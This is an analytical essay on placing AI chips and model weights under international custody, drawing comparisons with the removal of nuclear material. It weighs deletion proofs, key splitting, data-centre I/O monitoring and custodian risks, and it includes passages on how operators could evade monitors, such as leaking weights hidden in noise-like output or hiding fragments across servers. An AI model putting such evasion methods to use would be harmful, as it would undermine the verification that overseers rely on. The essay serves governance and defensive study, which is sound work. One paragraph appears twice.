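Sixteen H100-equivalents would use about as much power as one rack of ordinary processors, so no electricity company would notice them. A covert project with 500,000 would need about 250 megawatts. It could divide them among 500 sites of 1,000 each to avoid attention, but training a large model across so many sites would be slower and require a lot of data traffic between them. The people involved might also reveal the project, which is why supporters of both proposals want interviews and whistleblower protection.

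Visits to data centres need a clear purpose. One $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the site. They went to check that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

Chips might eventually have built-in locks and monitoring features that inspectors could trust, in which case countries would not have to gather them in declared places. The notes to MIRI's draft cite an estimate that features able to withstand a determined government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, according to the notes, the only feasible alternative to gathering the chips is destroying them.

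### Why the factories matter as much as the chips

Iran rebuilt its uranium stock after 2018 with the centrifuges it had kept, and chip factories could similarly replace surrendered chips on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To reach Plan A's 200 million by the start of 2029, factories would have to make almost 60 million a year on average. At that rate, three days of production would be enough for the scenario's entire covert project. An agreement that counted every existing chip but missed one week of production would leave more than a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

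Plan A would therefore station auditors in the factories to follow new chips to the whitesites. The auditors would also have to watch the components. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* recounts how Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a manufacturer still has to package it with memory to make a finished AI chip. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of the necessary memory after plans to restrict its export leaked, almost six months before the rules took effect in December 2024.

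A government negotiating over its chips would have even more warning. During a year of talks, it could buy dies and memory to assemble later in a small plant that no one had listed. The declaration would have to cover these parts, just as Libya's handover included centrifuge components as well as complete machines.

Secretly building a new factory would be much harder. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Readers discussing AI 2040 pointed to a press report that Chinese engineers had completed a prototype of such a machine in 2025 after years of state-backed work. The government's target for producing working chips with it was 2028.

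### Storing, moving or destroying the chips

A country could put its chips beyond its own use in several ways, and the choice affects how quickly it could change its mind.

| Option | Can the owner still use the chips? | What the owner would need to break out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in the owner's country | Yes, for permitted work | To expel the inspectors | Monitoring and limits on use |
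| Running abroad | Yes, over the internet | To recover or replace the chips and defeat any locks | New data centres and power plants |
| Storage abroad, switched off | No | To get the chips back or buy new ones | Lost income while the chips age |
| Destruction | No | New chips, and new factories if those are gone too | The full value of the chips |

Moving chips abroad would mainly delay a violation. If a government expelled inspectors from data centres on its own territory, it could start a banned training run the same day. If the chips were in another country, it would first have to retrieve or replace them, and others would see the attempt.

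Keeping the chips running abroad would be enormously expensive. Majkut and colleagues estimate that the expected growth in data centres will require $2 trillion of investment by 2030. One reader of Plan A, citing the chatbot Grok, wrote that Mongolia's whole grid has a capacity of only about two gigawatts, enough for some four million H100-equivalents, or 2% of the scenario's total. Plan A's reply was that AI would need new power plants wherever the chips were, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. That is a fair answer for future data centres, but the owners of existing ones would be leaving behind buildings and power connections they had already paid for.

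Storage abroad would be much cheaper for the custodian, who would need only guards and a dry warehouse. The owner, however, would gradually lose the value of the chips as they became outdated. A country that took its chips back after one year would recover most of their usefulness, but after five years it would get old hardware. Storage could therefore suit a short pause in AI development, since the chips would remain valuable enough to give both sides a reason to negotiate.

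Some of Plan A's critics would rather destroy a large share of the chips, along with the factories that make them and the chipmaking equipment inside. One argued that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so if an agreement failed, the world would still have time to negotiate another. Governments also have far more practice at controlling physical objects than at regulating research.

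The authors accepted that destroying the chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but their main worry was hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage while its rivals had millions, but it could be decisive if they had none. The critic answered that the hidden chips would wear out without replacements, making it harder to keep the project going for decades, and thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find it.

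Keeping the chips also has a serious drawback. Forethought compares them to dry tinder, because Plan A would let the world build up vast computing power while holding back the research that could use it. If the deal collapsed, companies could immediately use all those chips to build more powerful AI, and progress might be faster than if there had never been a deal. The AI Futures Project is aware of this danger and relies on the threat of destroying the data centres to prevent it.

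### Would governments accept such exposure?

That threat has drawn some of the strongest criticism. *AI 2040* describes an economy that depends on AI for almost everything, so a government that put its chips within a rival's reach would give that rival power over its economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the scenario, argues that Plan A offers no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators consider it dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it.

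One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better decision-making system. The author argued that even a loose arrangement would be much better than an unregulated race. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to send its chips abroad would want to know in advance what could cause it to lose them. Iran has refused to give up a few hundred kilograms of uranium partly because it is unsure what it would get in return, and the chips would be worth far more to their owners.

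One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system for making decisions. The author argued that even a loose arrangement would be much better than an unregulated race. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to send its chips abroad would want to know what could cause it to lose them. Iran has refused to part with a few hundred kilograms of uranium partly because it doubts what it would get in return, and the chips would be worth far more to their owners than the uranium is to Iran.

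Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they have interests of their own. They would host some of the most valuable military targets in the world. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, would also bargain over their cooperation. Plan A does offer other countries benefits, including access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create. But Norway and Albania both refused to take Syria's chemicals, which would have stayed on their territory for far less time than a data centre would.

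Others worry about privacy, because inspectors who could read everything that passed through the chips could also read users' business plans and private conversations. The author who replied to the essay said that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of use were private, and that rival plans would leave governments and companies with even more unchecked power. But more private use would give inspectors less to examine, and a government could hide banned work in it.

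Chip custody would also become less useful if researchers found a way to build dangerous AI with few chips, and several readers thought they probably would. The authors hope that requiring companies to publish their training methods would discourage them from investing in better ones, since competitors could copy the results. According to one reader, an author later conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to provide most of the slowdown in this research. If regulation failed, even a small hidden stock of chips could become dangerous without growing.

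## Handing over model weights

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. They brought locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of the company's newest models, for use on the Venado supercomputer. This account comes from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The transfer resembled the removal of uranium from Ulba, but OpenAI still had o3 afterwards.

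That was not a problem at Los Alamos, because the laboratory wanted to use the model and nobody had asked OpenAI to give it up, but it would be a serious one if a developer were trying to show that it had relinquished a dangerous model.

### Why sending the file subtracts nothing

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in a single byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a solid-state drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of work at the firm Amodo Design, describes tests in which filling a one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes, so an employee could copy the whole model in an afternoon.

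Running the copy would take only a little more equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the entire file. MIRI's draft agreement would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. Such a group could serve only a few users at a time, but that might be enough for a government that wanted the model for one secret project.

In uranium accounting, the amount removed is subtracted from the sender's stock. With model weights there is nothing to subtract, because the sender still has its copies after the transfer. The sender might then delete them, but the custodian would not see that happen.

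Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a developer will secretly keep a copy. Imagine 100 developers in this position, of whom 30 keep a copy and 70 delete everything. All 100 send the custodian an identical file, which passes every test the custodian can run. Thirty of the 100 still have the model, so the outsiders should be exactly as suspicious as they were before. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

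**(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3**

The two 1s are the chances that the file arrives if the developer kept a copy and if it did not. Evidence can change the 30% only if those two chances differ.

If outsiders see a 30% chance that a state has hidden uranium, or that a developer has hidden a copy of its weights, handing over the declared material would not change that estimate. But shipping uranium does reduce the most that the state could have left. If it ships 500 kilograms of declared U-235 and outsiders suspect it of hiding another 50, that maximum falls from 550 kilograms to 50. A developer that hands over its weights could still have the complete model, because a hidden copy is as good as the original. Libya's weapon designs raised the same difficulty because they could also be copied, although Libya had no means of building the weapon they described.

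### What a handover still achieves

A custodian who has the weights can test what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that one of the main difficulties in testing another country's model is making sure it is the right one. Inspectors could check this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. If the hash of the custodian's file matched that of the model running in the developer's data centre, the custodian would know that the developer had not sent a weaker version. The comparison requires access to the data centre, and it does not reveal whether the developer has a better model elsewhere.

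The custodian and its partners can also use the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described Venado as a shared resource for researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Keating reported that demand for the new tool was overwhelming and that one official was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it. Among rival states, shared access could end one side's monopoly on a powerful model, and that may be worthwhile even if nobody relinquishes anything.

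Handing over the weights also gives away the sender's secrets, because a rival who receives them can run the model, study its weaknesses and adapt it. A developer who planned to keep using the model for a secret advantage would lose more from this than one who had finished with it, so some cheats might refuse. If six of the 30 cheats in the example refused and all the honest developers agreed, 24 of the remaining 94 would still have a copy. The suspicion that a developer had kept a copy would fall only from 30% to about 26%.

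Despite these benefits, handing over weights gives thieves another target. Project Sapphire removed uranium from a poorly guarded plant, whereas transferring weights creates a second copy and leaves the first in place. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drawing on 2024 work by RAND, an American research organisation, warns that few if any institutions could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable hackers. If the danger is that a model might spread, sending it to a custodian could increase that danger.

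### Proving that a machine's memory is empty

Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, say it is impossible to prove that ordinary data has been deleted, since people can copy it any number of times. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) likewise says that someone who sends ordinary information can never be sure that the recipient has deleted it. If so, a developer could not prove that it had deleted its own copies of the weights.

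A developer can prove the narrower claim that one particular machine no longer holds the model. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines a "proof of secure erasure" as an exchange in which an inspector seeks evidence that a device has erased its memory. The inspector makes the device fill its memory with data the inspector chose, leaving no room for anything else, and then checks that the data is there.

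In the earliest version, from 2010, the inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the device's whole memory. The device must then return a short result that it can calculate only from all of them. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, explain that later versions avoid this large transfer by sending a short seed, from which the device generates the filler itself. The device could then cheat in a new way, by keeping the model in memory and recalculating pieces of the filler whenever the inspector asks for them.

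The designers prevent this by making recalculation slow. Each piece of filler depends on earlier pieces, which depend on still earlier ones, so a device that has deleted a piece must redo a long chain of work to recover it. The inspector asks for pieces from random locations and allows little time for each answer. The limit in the Amodo tests was one millisecond, in which the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. Rebuilding a missing piece would take at least 65,536.

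A device could also get the answer from another machine. Most earlier protocols assumed that the device couldn't communicate with other machines. Bursuc and colleagues showed that this assumption is unnecessary if the connection is too slow for the answer to arrive before the deadline. Inside a data centre, where connections take microseconds, the owner has to wipe all the machines at once. Otherwise, the owner could keep the model by moving it to another disk before each wipe.

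Engineers have only recently tried these methods on AI hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory, less than a two-millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. The Amodo engineers first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could generate the filler. From those measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a unit of one of Nvidia's large AI systems, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours.

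A wipe also leaves a little memory untouched, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. The Amodo team thinks it can keep this below one gibibyte, or about 0.1% of the example model. That is negligible for one tray, but if a data centre had 1,000 trays and each could hide that much, together they could in principle hold the whole model in pieces. The team has also not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

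Even a perfect wipe covers only the machines on the inspector's list, so it would miss a drive kept in someone's desk. If half of the 30 cheats had left their only hidden copies on listed machines, wiping those machines would cut the number of developers still holding the model from 30 in 100 to 15. But a cheat who knew that a wipe was coming would first copy the model to something else, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

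Erasure proofs would be most useful for equipment that is about to leave a guarded building. The inspector would then know that a server was not carrying the model out, without assuming anything about what its owner had done elsewhere. However, Gil-Pons and colleagues caution that the protocols are not designed to stop advanced forensic methods from recovering erased data, so inspectors might prefer to destroy old disks.

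### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics makes it possible to prove that data was deleted, but only if the holder received the data in quantum form. Nobody can make a perfect copy of a qubit, the unit of quantum data, when its state is unknown. Broadbent and Islam used this fact in 2020 to define "certified deletion", in which the recipient of an encrypted message sends back a certificate showing that the recipient has destroyed it.

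A sender can write a bit into a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. Reading the qubit in the same basis recovers the bit, while reading it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. In a typical scheme, the sender writes random bits, chooses a basis for each at random, and encrypts those choices. The bits written in one basis scramble the message, and the rest serve as a test.

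To delete the message, the holder reads every qubit in the second basis and returns the results. The sender checks the test bits. Since the holder doesn't know which qubits are tests, it can pass reliably only by reading almost all of them in the second basis, and this destroys the bits needed to unscramble the message. Suppose a holder reads 20 qubits in the first basis instead. Each has a one-in-two chance of being a test, and reading a test qubit in the first basis gives the wrong answer half the time, so each qubit has a one-in-four chance of exposing the holder. The holder's chance of passing is 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%.

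Once the holder gives a valid certificate of deletion, they cannot recover the message, even if they later obtain the key and have unlimited computing power. This is much stronger than deleting an ordinary encrypted file, since a hidden copy could become readable if the key leaked or someone broke the encryption.

Until recently, schemes that met the standard definition without idealised assumptions needed many qubits for every bit of the message, and stricter security required more. In October 2026 Chung and colleagues reduced this to slightly more than one qubit per bit for long messages. A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits. It would have needed about 1,000 trillion qubits at 128 qubits per bit, and would need a little over eight trillion with the new method. Both numbers are far beyond the capacity of any existing quantum memory.

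Even with better hardware, the original developer could not use certified deletion to prove that it had kept no copy of the weights, because it trained the model on ordinary chips and had the weights in ordinary memory from the beginning. Encoding a copy in qubits and later deleting them would leave the original untouched. Certified deletion could help a custodian prove that it had given up its own copy if it had never decrypted the weights. Once it decrypts them to run the model on ordinary chips, it can also save a copy.

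Other recent work has the same limit. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes how someone with only an ordinary computer could store encrypted data on a quantum server, then have the server either erase the data or return it and delete its own copy. That person could still keep the original. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) describes a related technique that revokes the ability to perform a calculation rather than access to data. This is closer to giving up a model, but the borrower must hold a quantum key that it never had in ordinary form.

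### Splitting the key among several parties

Encryption might make copies useless even if nobody can prevent copying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a gateway at the edge of a data centre that encrypts everything on its way out with two keys, one held by the developer and the other by the inspecting side. Nobody can read a copy of the resulting file unless both sides agree. In one variant, neutral parties also hold keys.

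This gives the inspecting side some leverage. If its checks found something suspicious, it could withhold its key until the developer explained. The developer would have spent heavily on training the model and would want to settle the matter quickly.

The parties could also relinquish the model permanently by destroying their keys. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so it is even easier to copy than the weights, and a promise to destroy it is no easier to check. But if opening the file requires every key, the file stays closed as long as one holder destroys its key and keeps no copy. If each of five holders has a 30% chance of secretly keeping its key, and they decide independently, the chance that all five keep their keys is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Allies would be more likely to cheat together, so the choice of holders matters.

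If every key is required while the model is still in use, one holder can block everyone else by withholding its key or accidentally losing it. Requiring only three of the five keys would avoid this, but then any three holders could open the file without telling the other two.

Splitting keys works only if the model was encrypted before anyone could take an unencrypted copy. A developer who trains a model normally, encrypts it and gives the keys to five governments may still have the unencrypted file. The chips also need the unencrypted weights whenever they run the model, so whoever controls the chips may be able to extract them.

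Designers of special hardware hope to close that second gap. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes tamper-resistant chips that would obey rules set by several parties through a secure cryptographic process, even if a government tried to interfere with them. Such chips would control how people used a model as well as who could open the file. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a review of verification methods, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that it will probably remain possible to evade checks built into chips or attached to them until much more research is done.

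### Custody from the first day of training

A custodian could be much more confident of holding the only copy of the weights if they had never existed anywhere else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions that countries might leave advanced AI development to a joint international project. If the project trained a model inside a jointly held data centre and kept the weights there, no company or government would have an earlier copy to hide.

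With an existing model, inspectors would need to know whether anyone had copied it at any time since training, including months before anyone discussed an agreement. Nobody kept a complete record of that period, and no inspection can create one afterwards. If a model were trained in a joint facility, inspectors could watch every way out from before the first weights existed. They would then have to show that their watch had never lapsed, which is still difficult, but they could record and check this as they went along.

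Researchers have begun to work out how such a watch might operate, mainly to check what AI chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching taps to every information-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would hash the passing data and give inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors could later demand the original data for any hash and have a secure facility examine it. If the operator substituted harmless data, its hash would not match. A gateway would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their headers.

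The taps don't detect someone carrying a copy of the weights out of the building. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a related design for MIRI, assumes that monitors would continuously track who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, and whether servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Memory wipes would add further protection. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the same problem, suggests tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

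A dishonest operator could still try to smuggle the weights out inside legitimate output, for example by altering digits that look like random noise. If a facility sends out a gigabit per second and the operator can hide stolen data in 1% of it, a one-terabyte model would leak in about nine days. At ten megabits per second, the same leak would take two and a half years. Scher and Thiergart favour tight limits on data flow to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together, but such limits would also slow theft.

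The joint project might need to move a finished model to another site, perhaps one better suited to serving users. A reader commenting on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, suggested requiring the hash of whatever left one monitored site to match the hash of whatever entered the next. This would work like the shipper/receiver comparison for uranium, except that a matching hash would prove only that the file had arrived unchanged, and wouldn't show whether someone had copied it on the way. The sites would therefore need to encrypt the file and keep the key from anyone handling the transfer.

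A lapse in custody would be much more serious for model weights than for uranium. After the lapse in Iran, inspectors could in principle measure the cylinders again. If the cameras in a joint data centre failed for two hours, inspectors could return, find the weights in place and confirm that their hash was correct, but they could not tell whether anyone had copied them. From then on, the custodian could only estimate how likely that was.

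The same problem weakens a common argument for random checks. Cankaya argues that a state cheating in secret is easier to deter than an open attacker, because inspectors need to catch it only once. This is persuasive for violations that must continue for months, such as a banned training run, but someone stealing weights may need to succeed only once. If inspectors discovered the theft a week later, they could punish the culprit but could no longer ensure that only one copy existed.

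Whistleblowers and staff interviews would probably help less here than in the search for hidden chips, because copying a model might take only one person with the right access. Baker and colleagues note that the effectiveness of both methods depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

None of the monitoring designs is ready for use at this scale. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a demonstration of their gateway would cost only about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the demonstration would still have to withstand skilled attackers. Governments would also have to decide to use the approach before a model's training began, so it cannot cover models that companies have already trained on their own machines.

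### Retraining the model

Even if a custodian perfectly secured the only copy of a model's weights, it would not have sole possession of the capability. The people who trained the model know how to do it again, and they can if they have the data and enough chips. In its discussion of shared keys, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that a developer denied access to its model would have to recreate it if the agreement collapsed.

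Retraining a model after handing over its weights might not take long. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train. At the speed assumed in MIRI's calculations, 10,000 H100s could repeat a run of that size in about 12 days. Later models may need much more computation, and a real project would also spend time on preparation and testing. But the developer would already know which methods worked and could skip many of the failed experiments. A country that had shipped away its enriched uranium and centrifuges would take far longer to replace them.

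The developer could also hand over its training code and data, but it could copy those files too. Its staff would remember much of what they had learned, and some might take that knowledge to another company.

Outsiders can reproduce some of a model's capability without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a proposed technical framework for limiting this, concentrates on unauthorised extraction of more sensitive information. It acknowledges that anyone allowed to collect a model's ordinary responses may still use them for training. A custodian who let many people use the model would therefore give away some of its capability. Letting nobody use it would avoid this but lose the benefits of shared access.

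A joint project would have to deal with both problems by restricting development outside the project. The version Wasil and colleagues describe would make some kinds of advanced AI development illegal anywhere else, and enforcing that ban would depend largely on controlling the chips.

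## Who could act as custodian for AI

Past nuclear custodians were states that already had far more of what they received. The United States took Kazakhstan's uranium and Libya's centrifuges, and Russia took Iraq's reactor fuel and, in 2015, most of Iran's enriched uranium. Both countries had thousands of nuclear weapons, so these deliveries added almost nothing to their power. Governments and companies held and destroyed Syria's chemicals while OPCW inspectors watched.

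None of these custodians had to keep the material for an owner who might want it back. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the United States planned to sell the diluted uranium from Kazakhstan in 1997 and keep the proceeds. Owners of AI chips would probably want to keep using them or recover them later. A custodian that received a better model than its own could also benefit from it immediately.

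### The IAEA's uranium bank at Ulba

The nearest working example of international ownership is a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) at Ulba, the plant that gave up its highly enriched uranium in 1994. This LEU bank exists for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel, perhaps because a supplier cuts them off for political reasons. The bank gives countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also produce bomb material.

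The IAEA owns and manages the uranium, but Kazakhstan is responsible for its security, safety and safeguards, so the guards work for Kazakhstan rather than the IAEA. The IAEA's board approved the project in 2010. The agency signed an agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015 and launched the bank in August 2017, and the uranium arrived in 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gave $50 million of the roughly $150 million budget, and governments gave the rest. The budget paid for about 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to run a large reactor for around three years.

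The IAEA wrote the rules for releasing fuel before anyone needed it, so governments don't have to negotiate over each request during a crisis. A member can buy from the bank only if a disruption has left it unable to get fuel on the market or from another government. The member must accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of the member's declared material and have no open dispute with it over safeguards. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank.

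LEU is much easier to entrust to someone than AI chips. The IAEA bought the bank's uranium from commercial suppliers, so nobody had to give it up. Kazakhstan would need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from it, and has none. The uranium also keeps for decades, and the IAEA could replace a stolen cylinder on the open market. By contrast, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3.1 billion at mid-2025 prices, some 20 times the bank's whole budget, and a host with enough electricity could be using them within weeks. Even with the easier material, the bank took seven years from approval to launch.

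### A rival state, a third country or an international body

The table compares three possible custodians for chips that have no built-in locks.

| | Rival state | Third country | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it use the chips? | Yes, with expert staff | Yes, or rent them out | Yes, if its members allowed it |
| Could it prevent theft? | Probably, except by its own agencies | Perhaps, with foreign help | Only with the host's guards and members' help |
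| Could the host seize them? | It already has them | Yes | Yes, since the body has no territory |
| What if the agreement ended? | The owner would depend on an adversary | Both sides would put pressure on the host | The chips might outlast the body |

A rival state has the best reasons both to guard the chips and to use them. How much computing power it would gain depends on how much it already has. If China had sent all its AI chips to the United States at the end of 2025, the United States would have received roughly two million H100-equivalents, a modest addition to its own stock. Sending all US chips to China would have multiplied China's computing power several times.

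A rival could also tamper with the chips, and recent trade between the United States and China suggests this would be a serious worry. Since January 2026, US rules have required certain Nvidia chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that this requirement heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. By mid-May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that none had shipped. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

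China had other reasons to hold back. It wants to build up its own chipmakers, and the American terms include a 25% share of the revenue. But a government wary of chips that have passed through an American laboratory would hardly trust chips stored for years in an American warehouse.

A third country would usually have less to gain from misusing the chips than a rival would, though it could rent them to someone able to use them. The main danger is that a stronger state might bribe, threaten or invade it. The owner would also depend on the host's politics for as long as the chips stayed there. One government controlled Libya's uranium concentrate when the IAEA counted it in 2004, but rival authorities had divided the country by the time ten drums went missing in 2023.

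Ownership by an international body would give all its members a say, but the chips would still have to be in some country. The authority Baruch proposed in 1946 would have faced the same difficulty. If Kazakhstan seized the LEU bank, the IAEA would have a good legal claim but no troops to enforce it. Staffing would also be a problem because the people best qualified to run an advanced data centre mostly work for the companies and governments that the body would have to restrain. Some might also report to their own governments.

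Model weights would be harder to protect than chips, since a thief could copy them without removing anything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes RAND's five levels of security. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only the highest levels are meant to stop attacks by states. RAND also found that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. An international body would have to get that help from a member state's security services, which might then be the most likely to steal the weights.

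For chips in storage, the best of these arrangements is probably an international owner in a third country, with inspectors from both rivals on site. Neither rival could then reach the chips without the other noticing. This arrangement would be much less suitable for unencrypted weights, since each additional group of inspectors might copy them.

### Getting the chips back

Earlier agreements on outside custody differed widely on whether owners could get their property back. The IAEA Statute provided for the prompt return of deposited plutonium for permitted uses, while Syria remained the owner of its chemicals but had no right to recover them. A custodian of AI chips would need terms between these. Custody would delay a violation only by the time it took to ship and reinstall the chips if owners could withdraw them on demand, but few owners would agree to take part if they could never withdraw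 their chips, since they would lose the chips' whole value.

One compromise would be a notice period followed by return of the chips in stages. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires a state to give three months' notice before leaving. Notice would give other governments time to respond, but they would also have to agree on how fast each side got its chips back.

Suppose one state has deposited a million chips and its rival 200,000. If each gets back 10% a month, the first state recovers 100,000 in the first month and the second 20,000, so the first keeps its five-to-one advantage throughout. If each instead gets back 20,000 a month, both have 200,000 after ten months. The stronger state would prefer the first rule and the weaker state the second. They would need to agree on a rule before the chips moved, because a custodian that chose one during a crisis would appear to take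 sides.

The custodian also needs to outlast the agreement. The IAEA would still exist if its members closed the LEU bank, and could sell or move the uranium. A new body that existed only under an AI treaty might lose its staff and legal authority if the treaty collapsed, leaving the host with a warehouse of valuable chips. The treaty could name a successor in advance or provide for the chips to be destroyed. Destruction would discourage the host from seizing them, but it could also tempt a state with fewer chips to wreck the agreement.

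Return terms matter much less for model weights, because the owner and the custodian could both keep copies. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key before the handover would protect them better.

### Proposals for an international custodian

Several proposals would put advanced AI under an international institution from the beginning. People associated with Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such development everywhere else. Companies could still build AI for narrower purposes. The consortium would concentrate on safety, work in highly secure facilities and share the benefits among its members.

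The consortium would train its own models, so no developer would have an earlier copy. The proposal leaves open how governments would come to accept the ban, and its success would depend on enforcing the ban against both companies and states.

Belfield divides the work among several institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would develop common safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. A registry would give each chip a unique number, and auditors would check a random selection. The plan depends on controlling supply, which may be easier for chips than for nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips involve only 1 to 3 companies, while each of the goods covered by the main nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

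Unlike these two institutions, a third would take possession of chips and weights. It would be a project led by the United States and its allies, and it would carry out the largest training runs under strict security. China would see this project as a rival's. Belfield's proposal leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a more recent proposal addressed mainly to European governments, comes closest to a full system of custody. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few sites, starting with existing large data centres. It would develop AI there and monitor everything that passed between the AI and the outside world. It could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and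 biological weapons. As conditions stabilised, member states would regain control of more of the computing power, under quotas based on population and need.

The organisation would be "multi-sovereign" in that states would keep the means to stop it. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off its chips remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people. In an organisation with 40 members, any 12 could shut down a dangerous project, but they could also cut off computing power that the other 28 relied on.

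The model for this organisation is the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, about two years after France proposed it, showing that governments can build a powerful joint institution quickly. But the Community's six members were already on the same side in the Cold War, and their companies kept their mines and steelworks. Handing most of the world's AI chips to a body that includes both the United States and China would be a much larger step.

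The strategy would also pressure governments that refused to join. France and Britain would warn that they might respond to uncontrolled AI development with trade restrictions, then sabotage and, in an extreme case, missile strikes on data centres. Threats of force helped get inspectors into Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Against the United States or China, such threats could start the kind of war the strategy is meant to prevent. Its author is unsure whether the strategy as a whole would do more good than harm.

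### When the custodian can use what it holds

The most serious objection to these proposals is that a custodian of working AI would have the power that the agreement was supposed to keep from any one party. The United States gained no new capability by taking Kazakhstan's uranium, but an organisation with most of the world's advanced chips and the best models could outdo any of its members at research, hacking or designing weapons. Whoever gained control of the organisation, whether a member state or its own leadership, would gain all of these abilities.

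Supporters of the multi-sovereign strategy accept the danger but argue that competition between states and companies would concentrate power anyway, with fewer checks. They may be right, but the strategy then depends heavily on how good its checks are. Off-switches held by many governments would be a strong defence against an open takeover, but a weaker one against officials who secretly used the AI for their own ends, because governments would have to discover the misuse before they could act. The switches also could not stop a smuggled copy of the weights running on other chips.

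Rules inside the institution could help with quiet misuse. To make a project run by the US government safer, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models. Staff would have protected ways to raise concerns and could trigger an emergency pause. She also wants the project to prepare for theft of the model weights and for an attempt to seize power from within. These are sensible precautions for any custodian, though a board can do little if the people running the AI ignore it.

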